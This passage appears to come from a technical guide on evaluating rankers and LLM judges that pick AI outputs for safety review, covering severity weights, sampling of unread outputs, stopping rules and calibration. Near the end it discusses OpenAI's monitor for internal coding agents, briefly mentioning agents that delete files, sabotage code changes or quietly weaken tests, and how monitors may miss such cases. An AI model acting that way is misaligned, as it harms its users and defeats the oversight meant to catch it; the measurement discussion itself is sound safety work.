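With linear gains, B and C nearly tie, because C's five minor violations make up for missing the critical one. With exponential gains, B beats A, even though A contains everything in B and four more violations. B overtakes A when a critical violation is worth more than about 4.2 minor ones. That ratio is 3 with linear gains and 7 with exponential gains, so the choice of formula determines whether A or B scores higher.

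Small changes to the discount also matter. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original formula divides the gain at rank i by log₂ i from rank 2 onward, so the first two ranks keep their full value. With linear gains, this formula scores C clearly higher than B, at 3.56 against 3.00.

The best possible queue has to come from all the day's outputs, as Järvelin and Kekäläinen stress. If a team only has grades for the five outputs reviewers read, and builds the best possible queue from those, queues B and C would both score 1.0 because their outputs are already in the best order. A would come last with 0.75.

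### When a discount makes sense

DCG lowers the value of later results because a person using a search engine may stop before reaching them. Järvelin and Kekäläinen suggest a logarithm with base 2 for impatient searchers and base 10 for patient ones. They argue that a designer should discount the fiftieth document, even though someone who reads that far gets its full value, because users become less and less likely to reach documents further down the list.

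This reply doesn't help a review team that has a fixed budget and pays its reviewers to finish the queue. If the reviewers read all five outputs the same day and a few minutes' delay makes no difference, the team should add up the gains without the discount. A then beats B whatever positive values the team gives to minor and critical cases.

Some discount for later positions is right if delay does harm. The relative may send her savings while the scam letter waits in the queue. But the logarithmic discount isn't based on how quickly that happens. At three minutes per output, a single reviewer reaches the critical case 12 minutes later in queue A than in queue B. Queue B is better only if those 12 minutes would do more harm than leaving four minor violations unread.

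The mismatch is larger over the invented service's full week. Its 13 reviewers can open the first 13 outputs at the same time, yet DCG gives the thirteenth only 26% of its full value. Between ranks 5,000 and 10,000, which reviewers reach half a week apart, the weight falls only from 8.1% to 7.5%. A team that cares about delay would do better to discount by time. If it estimates that half of the remaining preventable harm from a scam happens each day, a scam letter read after two days should count a quarter as much as one read immediately.

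### Recall for each severity grade

Recall needs no discount, and a team can calculate it separately for each grade. Suppose the 1,000 weekly violations in the invented service consist of 900 minor, 90 serious and 10 critical ones, and the team is considering a replacement for its current ranker:

| Severity grade | Violations | Found by current ranker | Found by candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 900 | 350 (39%) | 250 (28%) |
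| 2 (serious) | 90 | 45 (50%) | 63 (70%) |
| 3 (critical) | 10 | 5 (50%) | 9 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 322 (32%) |

The current ranker has higher ordinary recall, but the candidate has higher recall for serious and critical cases. This table is the most informative result the team could publish, because anyone can apply their own priorities to it.

Severity-weighted recall reduces the table to one number. It gives each grade a weight, adds up the weights of the violations found, and divides by the total weight of all violations:

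severity-weighted recall = Σ (weight × violations found) / Σ (weight × all violations)

The sums run over the grades. The winner depends on the weights:

| Weights for grades 1, 2 and 3 | Current ranker | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.0% | 32.2% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 41.0% | 36.3% |
| 1, 3, 7 | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| 1, 8, 24 | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 46.4% | 63.6% |

Researchers have used weights as steep as those in the last two rows. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. Järvelin and Kekäläinen tried 1, 10 and 100 on five search systems and 20 topics, and found that weights can change the systems' order too. One system had a higher NDCG than another when all relevant documents counted equally (0.292 against 0.287), but a lower one with the steep weights (0.211 against 0.236). With so few topics, most such differences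 were not statistically significant.

Steep weights also make the result depend on very few cases. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, missing a single critical violation lowers weighted recall by 3.6 points. Järvelin and Kekäläinen describe a similar problem in work by Voorhees, who varied the weight of highly relevant documents from 1 to 1,000. Voorhees recommended moderate values because test collections contain few such documents and extreme weights make the results unstable.

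### A minimum for the gravest cases

With any fixed weights, a ranker can make up for missing a critical case by finding enough minor violations. To prevent this, a team can require a minimum recall for the most severe grade, say 90%, and use weighted recall only to choose among the rankers that meet it. The current ranker would then be rejected, however many minor violations it found.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework for grading medical answers, applies the same idea to a single output. Several models score an answer on seven kinds of harm, and the framework takes the median score for each kind. If any median reaches 0.4, the framework classes the answer as critical. A weighted total of the seven scores is only a summary. An answer that scores 0.9 for one kind of harm and 0 for the other six would look harmless by its equally weighted average of 0.13, but the rule would still class it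 as critical.

A minimum recall for critical cases is hard to verify with so few cases. The candidate found 9 of 10, but the 95% Wilson interval for its recall runs from 60% to 98%. The current ranker found 5 of 10, and its interval runs from 24% to 76%, so the two overlap. For a team to be 95% confident that recall for critical cases is at least 90%, a ranker would have to catch 29 randomly drawn critical cases without a miss. At 10 critical cases per million outputs, a random sample would need about 2.9 million outputs to contain that many. In practice, the team would have to add critical cases from past incidents or deliberate tests, which may be easier or harder to detect than those in ordinary traffic.

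### Who should set the weights

Järvelin and Kekäläinen call the choice of gain values "inherently quite arbitrary", but add that treating all relevant documents as equal is just as arbitrary and harder to justify. They advise testing several sets of weights, from flat to steep, unless the situation requires a particular set.

Published weights have different origins. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice assistants, assigned them by type of harm: 10 for threats to life, 5 for fraud or financial loss, 4 for failing a vulnerable customer, 2 for breaches of privacy and 1 for poor service. It set the weights of 18 items by hand and recorded a reason for each. *First, do NOHARM* searched for weights that kept the ranking of the tested models stable. Its weights treat a severe medical error as 24 times as bad as a mild one, but a stable ranking is not evidence for that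 ratio.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derived weights from comparisons. Language models picked, from four questions at a time, the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model called the Bradley–Terry model then turned these choices into a weight for each of 15,000 questions, from 0.07 to about 105. The most harmful error therefore counts roughly 1,500 times as much as the least harmful.

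Judges find it easier to compare two errors than to invent a number for each, but these ratios measure how consistently judges call one error worse than another, not how much worse it is. Everyone would agree that losing $110 is worse than losing $100. With enough such comparisons, the model would rate the larger loss as far worse, though it is only 10% bigger. The method's order is therefore more trustworthy than its ratios.

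Safety policy staff should set the weights, because the weights determine which harms the service will tolerate in order to catch others. The ranker's developers shouldn't set them alone, since they could pick values that favour their own model. The candidate finds 18 more serious violations and 4 more critical ones than the current ranker, but 100 fewer minor ones. Policy staff don't need a formula to decide whether they would accept that trade-off. They should set the weights before they see which ranker scores higher.

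Evaluators should also consult more than one group of graders. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* examined whether trained raters were more likely to have called an image unsafe when a group graded it as more harmful. For East Asian raters, this likelihood didn't rise consistently between grades 1 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Giving a 3 a large weight would then magnify a distinction that the trained raters didn't share. The researchers warn against using such results to exclude a group, because its members may see harms that the trained raters' guidelines miss.

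### Can LLM judges reproduce the human order?

Human severity grades are expensive, so a team may want an LLM judge to supply them. Researchers usually test such judges with a correlation. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its position in the ranking and measures how closely the two sets of positions match. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's tau uses the same scale. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves.

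*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations between LLM judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The correlation was only 0.483 when GPT-4o graded counselling responses on five subjective aspects of safety.

One of the higher results comes from Anthropic's *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool that tests models for a chosen behaviour, such as self-preservation or sabotage. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The researchers graded 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75.

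With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's prompts by studying the mistakes of these two models, which probably helped both. More importantly for a review team, the scores measure how strongly a behaviour is present, not how much harm it does. A transcript full of flattery could score 9 while a half-hearted attempt at sabotage scores 4.

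Lei and colleagues measured something closer to severity. They had 25 graduate students compare 1,500 of the questions, with three students judging each set of four. The students' order had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the language models' order. Agreement rose as the researchers combined more judgments from either the students or the models. Part of the correlation could reflect subject matter, since people and models might both rate medical questions above trivia. To check, the researchers shuffled the models' scores within each of 38 groups of similar questions 9,999 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.71. The students and models therefore agreed to some extent within groups, but the test doesn't show how much.

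The students and the models were judging the possible consequences of a wrong answer, so they had to guess whether the user would act on it or catch the mistake in time. Lei and colleagues think this guesswork explains much of the remaining disagreement. Reviewers face the same uncertainty when they grade the scam letter, because they don't know whether anyone sent it.

Correlations between human raters provide a baseline for these figures. In *Chain of Risk*, judges' and humans' ratings of final responses on a five-point severity scale had a Pearson correlation of 0.820, compared with 0.780 between the humans. But the researchers balanced the 80 examples across types of failure, so the sample contained far more clear contrasts than a review queue would.

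Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, got a less favourable result with older judges. Pairs of students rated three small models' responses to each of 984 prompts, and three larger models, the judges, did the same. The researchers compared the resulting rankings using rank-biased overlap, which averages the proportion of items two rankings share in their top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, with a parameter p that controls how much the top counts. Overlap was between 0.52 and 0.61 for judges and students, but between 0.69 and 0.79 among the judges. Agreement among judges is therefore a poor substitute for agreement with people. The judges also called fewer responses harmful than the students did.

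A single correlation can also hide low agreement on some types of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly high agreement among judges on violence and extremism, but low agreement on operational misuse. *SHARP* (2026), which studied social harms, found only moderate agreement on which prompts drew the worst responses, and agreement varied by type of harm. A team should calculate the correlation separately for each type of violation it reviews.

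Some tests that appear to validate a severity scale don't check whether it ranks harms in the right order. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model graded counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and two experts then judged only whether each of 100 dialogues was harmful. Kappa was between 0.327 and 0.387, but even a perfect kappa would not have shown that the model could tell a 3 from a 5.

Correlation also does not detect errors that shift every grade equally. A judge that marks everything one grade too low correlates perfectly with people, but if the service sends every grade 3 to an urgent queue, that judge would leave the queue empty. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on general tasks, not safety. It found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with humans, but only 27 of those also passed a kappa-based test of agreement.

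### High correlation with a poor order at the top

Correlations penalize misordering two harmless outputs about as much as misordering the two most severe. Suppose people rank 100 outputs by severity, and a judge reproduces their order exactly, except that it puts the five most severe outputs in positions 11 to 15. The next ten outputs then each move up five places.

Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places each output moved and n is the number of outputs. Five outputs moved 10 places and ten moved 5, so Σd² is 500 + 250 = 750. The correlation is above 0.99, and Kendall's tau is 0.98, but a reviewer who reads the top ten sees none of the five gravest outputs. Rank-biased overlap is only 0.40 when p is set to 0.9 to give the top of the list extra weight. Atil and colleagues set p close to 1, so their figures give the top little extra weight.

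Gupta and colleagues report that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale. But they checked this by sorting scores into three bands, the highest running from 7 to 10. A judge could put every transcript in the right band and still rank all the transcripts that people scored 7 above those they scored 10.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested LLM judges on search rankings built directly from human relevance labels, which are the best possible by human standards. The judges struggled to order these rankings correctly and rated every LLM-based ranker above them. Relevance differs from harm, but if a safety team tests an LLM ranker against severity grades assigned by an LLM, it could similarly overrate the ranker because the ranker shares the judge's preferences. People should assign the grades for at least the gravest cases, and the team should check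 how many of those cases fall within the review budget.

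## Estimating what the reviewers never saw

In the invented service, the 600 missed violations are scattered among 990,000 unread outputs. People have to read some of those outputs to estimate how many violations were missed, and therefore to estimate recall.

Even when most items in the review queue belong there, reviewers can infer little about the rest of the traffic. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers graded 1,000 posts that the social network's moderation service had labelled and another 1,000 drawn at random from all posts. The service's precision was 83.7% on the labelled posts, but its recall was only 22.2% on the random ones.

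### Reading a random sample

The team draws outputs at random from below the cutoff and has people grade them without seeing the scores. It then multiplies the share that are violations by the total number of outputs below the cutoff to estimate how many violations the reviewers never saw, and calculates an interval for that estimate.

Suppose people grade 10,000 of the 990,000 unread outputs, which doubles the week's reading, and find six violations. That rate of 0.06% implies about 594 missed violations and a recall of 400/994, or 40%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 272 to 1,295 missed violations, so recall could be from 24% to 60%.

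In a sample of 3,000, each violation found represents 330 in the remainder. Estimated recall would be 55% with one violation found and 29% with three. The probability that the sample contains no violations is (1 − 600/990,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 16%.

The remainder may contain violations even if the sample has none. If the violation rate were v, the chance of finding no violations in 3,000 readings would be (1 − v)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once v passes about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 990 violations. At that confidence level, the team has shown only that recall is at least 400/1,390, or about 29%.

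To show a recall of at least 90% with 400 finds, the team would have to rule out more than 44 misses, a rate of 0.0045%. That takes about 67,000 readings with no violations, which would use the whole review budget for nearly seven weeks. A ranker with a true recall of 90% would have a 5% chance of passing this test. A ranker that missed only four violations would still fail about a quarter of the time.

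A team can spread the work over time by reading 3,000 random outputs from the remainder every week for 13 weeks, and can expect to find about 24 violations. If it finds 24 and the queue contains an average of 400 violations a week, the interval for recall narrows to between 31% and 49%. This estimates average recall for the quarter, so the ranker could have started well and got worse.

### Sampling by score

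Missed violations are usually more common just below the cutoff than at the bottom of the list, so a team can find more of them by sampling more heavily near the cutoff. In its estimate, the team then needs to weight each graded output by the number of outputs it represents, as with the reference set.

Suppose 450 of the 600 missed violations are among the 90,000 outputs nearest the cutoff, and the other 150 are among the remaining 900,000. The table compares four ways to allocate 3,000 readings. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true figure of 600.

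| Readings near the cutoff | Readings from the rest | Violations the team can expect to find | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 273 (no extra weight) | 2,727 | 1.8 | 445 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.3 | 329 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 10.2 | 394 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 14.5 | 1,168 |

The last design finds the most violations but gives by far the worst estimate. In most weeks, its 100 readings from the lower part include no violations, so the estimate is near 450. About once in 60 weeks, they include one, which counts as 9,000 violations in the estimate.

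*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in estimates of how often language models write faulty code. Where the sampling covered the failures poorly, weighted estimates fell far below the true count, or rose far above it when the sample included a single rare failure. Unweighted sampling with the same number of labels usually found no failures.

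*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) split its sample by whether its scanner had flagged the transcript, aiming to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. The study still had difficulty reaching its target of 100 confirmed positives, and the intervals for the scanner's recall were wide.

### Pinterest's daily estimates

Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain how the company estimates prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. Each item gets a sampling weight:

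w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views, s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies, and the exponents ν and γ control how much each affects the weight w. The system draws items with probability proportional to w. In production both exponents are 1, so doubling an item's views doubles its weight, and doubling its score nearly doubles it. The small constant ε keeps low-scoring items in the draw, because weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection. Items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median.

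A language model labels the selected items, with daily budgets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels in three representative policy areas. If p is an item's probability on each draw and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

Most AI outputs reach only one person, so a review team could set C to 1 for each output. The formula would then estimate the base rate of violations. The team could multiply that rate by the number of outputs to estimate the total number of violations, then divide the number its reviewers found by that total to estimate recall.

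Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in the three policy areas. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 10,000 labels at γ = 4 were equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

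The researchers also made the simulated risk score worse at separating violations from harmless items. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 27% when the score was moderately degraded and by 63% when it was severely degraded. For a team checking its own ranker, the method's main advantage is that a bad ranker makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, provided the labels are right. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check how accurate the system is in production.

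### When a judge does the grading

Replacing human graders with an LLM judge makes large samples affordable, but the judge's mistakes then enter the estimate. Two rates describe them: the judge's recall and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. If θ is the true base rate, the judge's flag rate is:

flag rate = recall × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

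θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% reads all 1,000,000 of the service's outputs. It flags 900 violations and 4,995 harmless outputs, so the uncorrected count is 5,895, nearly six times the true figure. The correction gives (0.005895 − 0.005) / 0.895 = 0.001, or 1,000 violations, which is exactly right. But the team has to know the specificity very precisely:

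| Specificity the team uses | Estimated violations |
|---|---|
| 99.0% | −4,612 |
| 99.4% | −117 |
| 99.5% (the true value) | 1,000 |
| 99.6% | 2,115 |
| 100% | 6,550 |

An error of half a percentage point in the judge's specificity misstates the number of false positives by 5,000 in a million outputs, five times the 1,000 actual violations. Even an error of a tenth of a point doubles the estimate or makes it negative. An error in the judge's recall changes the estimate much less. If the team used a recall of 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate 1,126 violations.

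Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected estimate that includes the uncertainty in both rates:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here f is the flag rate among n outputs, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless outputs, and q₁ is the recall measured on m₁ violations. At a base rate θ of 0.1%, the factor (1 − θ)² is 0.998 and θ² is one in a million. Nearly all the human grading should therefore go into measuring specificity.

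People would have to grade about 76,000 harmless outputs to measure a specificity near 99.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, which is half the base rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, measured its judge's specificity on 94 cases. The judge got 91 right, or 96.8%, with a Wilson interval from 91% to 99%. The study included this uncertainty in its results. An interval that wide would be useless for violations that occur once in a thousand outputs, though it can be tolerable when the condition being counted is common.

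Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false. Pinterest normally tracks the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If prevalence suddenly seems to rise, the company relabels the same sample and has experts check the positives that affect the estimate most.

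A review team can avoid most of the specificity problem by having people check every flag in the sample, so that the judge's false alarms don't affect the estimate. If the judge reads a sample of 100,000 outputs from the unread remainder, it flags about 555, and people read those instead of all 100,000. They find about 55 violations. Dividing 55 by the judge's recall of 90% gives an estimate of 61 violations in the sample, or about 600 in the whole remainder.

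The result now depends on the judge's recall for violations that the ranker missed. These may be harder to detect than the ones in the reference set, especially if the judge and the ranker rely on similar models. If the judge catches only 45% of them, the team will estimate 300 missed violations when there are 600.

Error rates can also change when the model under review changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus 1) to measure how well judges recognised correct answers to exam questions. A perfect judge scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3. Because the correction divides by J, a low score magnifies any error in the assumed rates. In one comparison of two models, applying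 error rates measured on one model to both produced a confident result in favour of the worse model. A review team should therefore measure its judge's error rates again when the service adopts a new model.

### Why some human sampling has to continue

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's labels on many outputs with human grades on a few. Its usual form, as Fiedler writes it, is simple enough to calculate by hand:

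estimate = human violation rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate in the remainder − judge's flag rate in the sample)

Suppose people grade 10,000 random outputs from the remainder and find six violations, a rate of 0.06%. The judge flags 0.65% of the same sample but only 0.55% of the whole remainder, which suggests the sample happened to contain a larger share of suspicious outputs than the remainder does. With λ set to 0.1, the estimate becomes 0.06% + 0.1 × (0.55% − 0.65%) = 0.05%, or 495 missed violations instead of 594.

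The judge's bias cancels out because its mistakes affect both flag rates equally on average. λ sets how much weight the judge's labels get. When the judge has labelled the whole remainder, the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate is close to the judge's precision there, which is the share of its flags that are correct. That share is only about one in ten for this judge, so using it reduces the variance by only about 9%. If its specificity were 99.99% instead of 99.5%, the reduction would be about 76%. Prediction-powered inference avoids the very large errors of the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it can't save much human work unless the judge makes very few false alarms.

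Random human sampling also has to continue after the judge seems good enough. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in public chatbot rankings, where the organiser chooses which models people compare. Its method divides each human result by its probability of selection, as Pinterest's does. The paper proves that a better judge reduces the random human sampling needed, but that with an imperfect judge the sampling rate can't fall to zero without making the results unreliable.

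For example, suppose the judge in the invented service flags half as many outputs next month. There may be fewer violations, or users may have found phrasings that the judge doesn't recognise. The team can't tell which happened unless people grade a new random sample of outputs.

### Stopping rules from legal review

Lawyers faced this problem before AI developers did. In a large lawsuit, a party may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too big to read in full, so a model ranks the collection and people read from the top. The lawyers need to know when they have found enough, and courts have sanctioned parties for failing to meet the recall they had promised. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) examined the rules for when to stop reading and found most of them statistically invalid.

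Under a common rule called "accept on zero", lawyers who think they are nearly finished read a random sample of the unread documents and stop if none is relevant. Otherwise they continue reviewing and test again later. Each new test is another chance to pass by luck. In the invented service, a sample of 3,000 has a 16% chance of containing no violations even though 600 remain. A team that ran the test once a week for four weeks would have a 51% chance of drawing at least one such sample, even if the ranker did not improve.

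Estimating recall repeatedly and stopping when the estimate first reaches the target has the same flaw. Lewis and colleagues prove this for a collection in which every document is relevant. If the lawyers follow 10 randomly chosen documents and stop once they have come across five, they will have found about 45% of the collection on average, not 50%.

Another rule, the countdown method, estimates the total number of relevant documents from an early sample and stops the review when reviewers have found that many. If the invented service took a random sample of 5,000 outputs and found one violation instead of the expected five, it would estimate a total of 200. Its reviewers find 400, so its estimated recall would be 200%.

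Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids these errors by fixing the stopping point in advance. The lawyers first collect a random sample of r relevant documents. For a target recall t and 95% confidence, they calculate the smallest whole number j for which:

Σ C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95, summed over k from 0 to j − 1

C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. The lawyers then review the collection in ranked order and stop when they reach the jth document from the sample. With 14 sample documents and a target of 80%, they have to reach all 14. If they had found less than 80% of the relevant documents, the chance of having reached all 14 would be below 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%.

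The table applies the rule to an 80% target. The last column gives the average number of random readings the invented service would need to collect the sample.

| Violations in the sample | Number that must be above the cutoff | Share | Random readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 14,000 |
| 22 | 21 | 95% | 22,000 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 30,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 50,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 158,000 |

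A larger sample takes more work to collect but lets reviewers stop sooner. If the sample contains only 14 violations, the cutoff has to include the lowest-scoring one, which could be almost anywhere in the ranked list. In tests on news articles, the highest total review effort for one topic was 14 times as great with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. A sample of 14 required the least total effort for a topic that was rare but easy for the ranker to find, because collecting each relevant document meant reviewing about 410 irrelevant ones.

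The rule also works on a fixed ranking, so a safety team could use it to choose a cutoff. The invented team could use it to work out how far down the list reviewers have to read for 80% recall, and therefore how many reviewers to ask for. But unlike a law firm, which can keep reading until it reaches the target, the invented team has to stop after 10,000 outputs, even if reaching 80% recall would take more.

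The guarantee also covers only one complete collection, while a service receives new outputs all the time. Lewis and colleagues leave this case to future work, and they leave open what to do when graders disagree. If graders mark one harmless output as a violation and the ranker puts it near the bottom, a rule that requires finding all 14 could force reviewers to read almost everything.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), by the same three researchers, studies less formal rules, including one that uses a model to estimate how many relevant documents remain. A version of that rule came closest to the target recall on average among those tested, but it carries no guarantee. A safety team should be especially cautious with these estimates, because a model that gives a new kind of violation a score near zero will also leave it out of the count.

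### Retraining on what the ranker chose

Reviewers' grades are convenient training data, but they exist only for outputs that the ranker selected. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

Suppose half of the service's 1,000 violations are scam letters and half are stories that contain dangerous medical advice. The ranker finds 390 of the letters and 10 of the stories. If the team retrains it on the reviewed outputs, stories will make up only 2.5% of the violations in the training data, compared with half in the traffic. The new version will probably get better at finding scams, but it can't learn from the stories the old version missed because no one graded them. The outcome is worse if the team treats unread outputs as harmless, because 490 dangerous stories are then labelled as safe in the training data.

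If the retrained ranker finds 450 letters and five stories, precision and overall recall both rise even though reviewers now see very few stories. Reviewers can't detect this problem from the queue.

The remedy is to reserve some readings for outputs chosen at random. If the invented team spent 1,000 of its 10,000 weekly readings this way, it would find about 30 missed violations a year, and more if it also sampled by score. OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged traffic serves a similar purpose, but a language model reads it first, so the sample can reveal only the misses that model detects. As with the reference set, any violations kept for measuring recall have to stay out of training.

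Complaints and appeals bring in other missed cases, but they are selective too. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, argue that such reports are poor estimates of the number of errors but useful as limits. If a platform made T correct removals and later confirmed C reports of violations it had missed, then:

recall ≤ T / (T + C)

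In the invented service, 100 confirmed complaints about unread outputs would show that recall is at most 400/500, or 80%. The true figure is 40%, so the limit is loose, but it holds regardless of who complains. It requires that T include everything the platform caught by any route, and that the complaints concern real violations under the same policy. If nobody complains, the limit is 100%, which gives the team no information.

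### OpenAI's employee reports

This reasoning applies to OpenAI's claim in March 2026 that a monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged every case employees reported separately, and others that might have gone unnoticed. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) also reports that the monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many caused by OpenAI's own tests, and no real session reached the highest severity level.

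The result is encouraging, because a monitor should at least catch violations that are obvious to the people using the agents. But the result shows recall only on violations that somebody noticed and reported. If employees noticed and reported 40 of the invented service's 1,000 violations, a ranker could catch all 40 but only 360 of the other 960. Its recall would be 100% on reported violations and 40% overall.

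The claim would be stronger evidence about overall recall if employees were equally likely to notice every kind of violation. Ecologists use a similar assumption to count animals. They mark some, catch a second group later, and estimate the total from the share of the second group that is marked. If every reported case was also flagged, the same calculation puts recall at 100%. Agarwal and colleagues reject this method for content moderation because both routes are more likely to catch obvious errors. Coding agents probably have the same problem. The employee and the monitor are both likely to catch an agent that deletes the employee's files, but both may miss one that quietly weakens a test. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

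The number of reports also matters, but IT Brief UK doesn't give it. If the monitor caught 10 out of 10, its recall on cases of that kind could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. With 59 out of 59, the lower limit would be 95%.

OpenAI's other evidence has similar limits. The monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier in several ways than real use. It also said that it couldn't yet measure false-negative rates on real traffic with confidence and would need more targeted tests to do so.

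Having people grade a random sample of unflagged sessions would complement those tests, but the sample would have to be very large to rule out rare violations. If people read 3,000 such sessions and found no violations, up to 0.1% of the rest could still contain violations. That is as many as 10,000 missed cases per 10 million sessions, ten times the number of moderate alerts the monitor raised in five months.

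## Making scores agree with human graders

Human grades from above and below the cutoff also let a team check whether its ranker is calibrated, meaning that its scores, read as probabilities, match the rates at which graders find violations. For example, graders should find violations in about 80% of the outputs that score close to 0.8. Many rankers order outputs well but are far from calibrated.

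### Comparing scores with grades

A team tests calibration by sorting graded outputs into score bands. For each band, it compares the average score with the share that graders called violations. Researchers call a plot of the results a reliability diagram. For the invented service, a table of the same results might look like this, with the counts in the lower two bands estimated from samples:

| Score | Outputs | Average score | Violations | Violation rate |
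|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 400 | 4% |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 90,000 | 0.30 | 450 | 0.5% |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 0.01 | 150 | 0.017% |

The scores rank outputs usefully, since violations are 240 times as common in the top band as in the bottom one. But the scores are far too high to be read as probabilities, because they add up to 44,000 violations a week and there are only 1,000.

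The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and violation rate, weighted by the number of outputs in each band:

ECE = Σ (outputs in band / all outputs) × |average score − violation rate|

The expected calibration error (ECE) in this example is 0.01 × 0.76 + 0.09 × 0.295 + 0.90 × 0.0098 = 0.043, or 4.3%. Reviewers read only the top band, where the average score is 80% but graders find violations in 4% of outputs. This band contains 1% of all outputs, so its gap of 76 points adds less than one point to the ECE. The overall figure therefore still looks good, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a safety classifier with the same ECE as well calibrated.

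If the base rate were 0.001, a program that gave every output a score of 0.001 would have an ECE of zero but no ability to rank. *TCE* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration, explains why the ECE misleads when one class is very rare. Most predictions fall into a single band, so the ECE mostly compares the average score with the base rate.

Bands with equal numbers of outputs help only a little. With ten such bands, the top one would hold 100,000 outputs with an average score of 0.35 and a violation rate of 0.85%, and the reviewers' queue would make up a tenth of it. The ECE also falls as the test set grows, even if calibration stays the same, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). A team learns more from the reliability table than from the ECE, particularly from the rows near the cutoff. The top row needs no extra grading because reviewers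 already read those outputs.

### When calibration matters

If reviewers read the top 10,000 outputs from one ranker, calibrating its scores with a strictly increasing transformation doesn't change which outputs they read, because the order stays the same.

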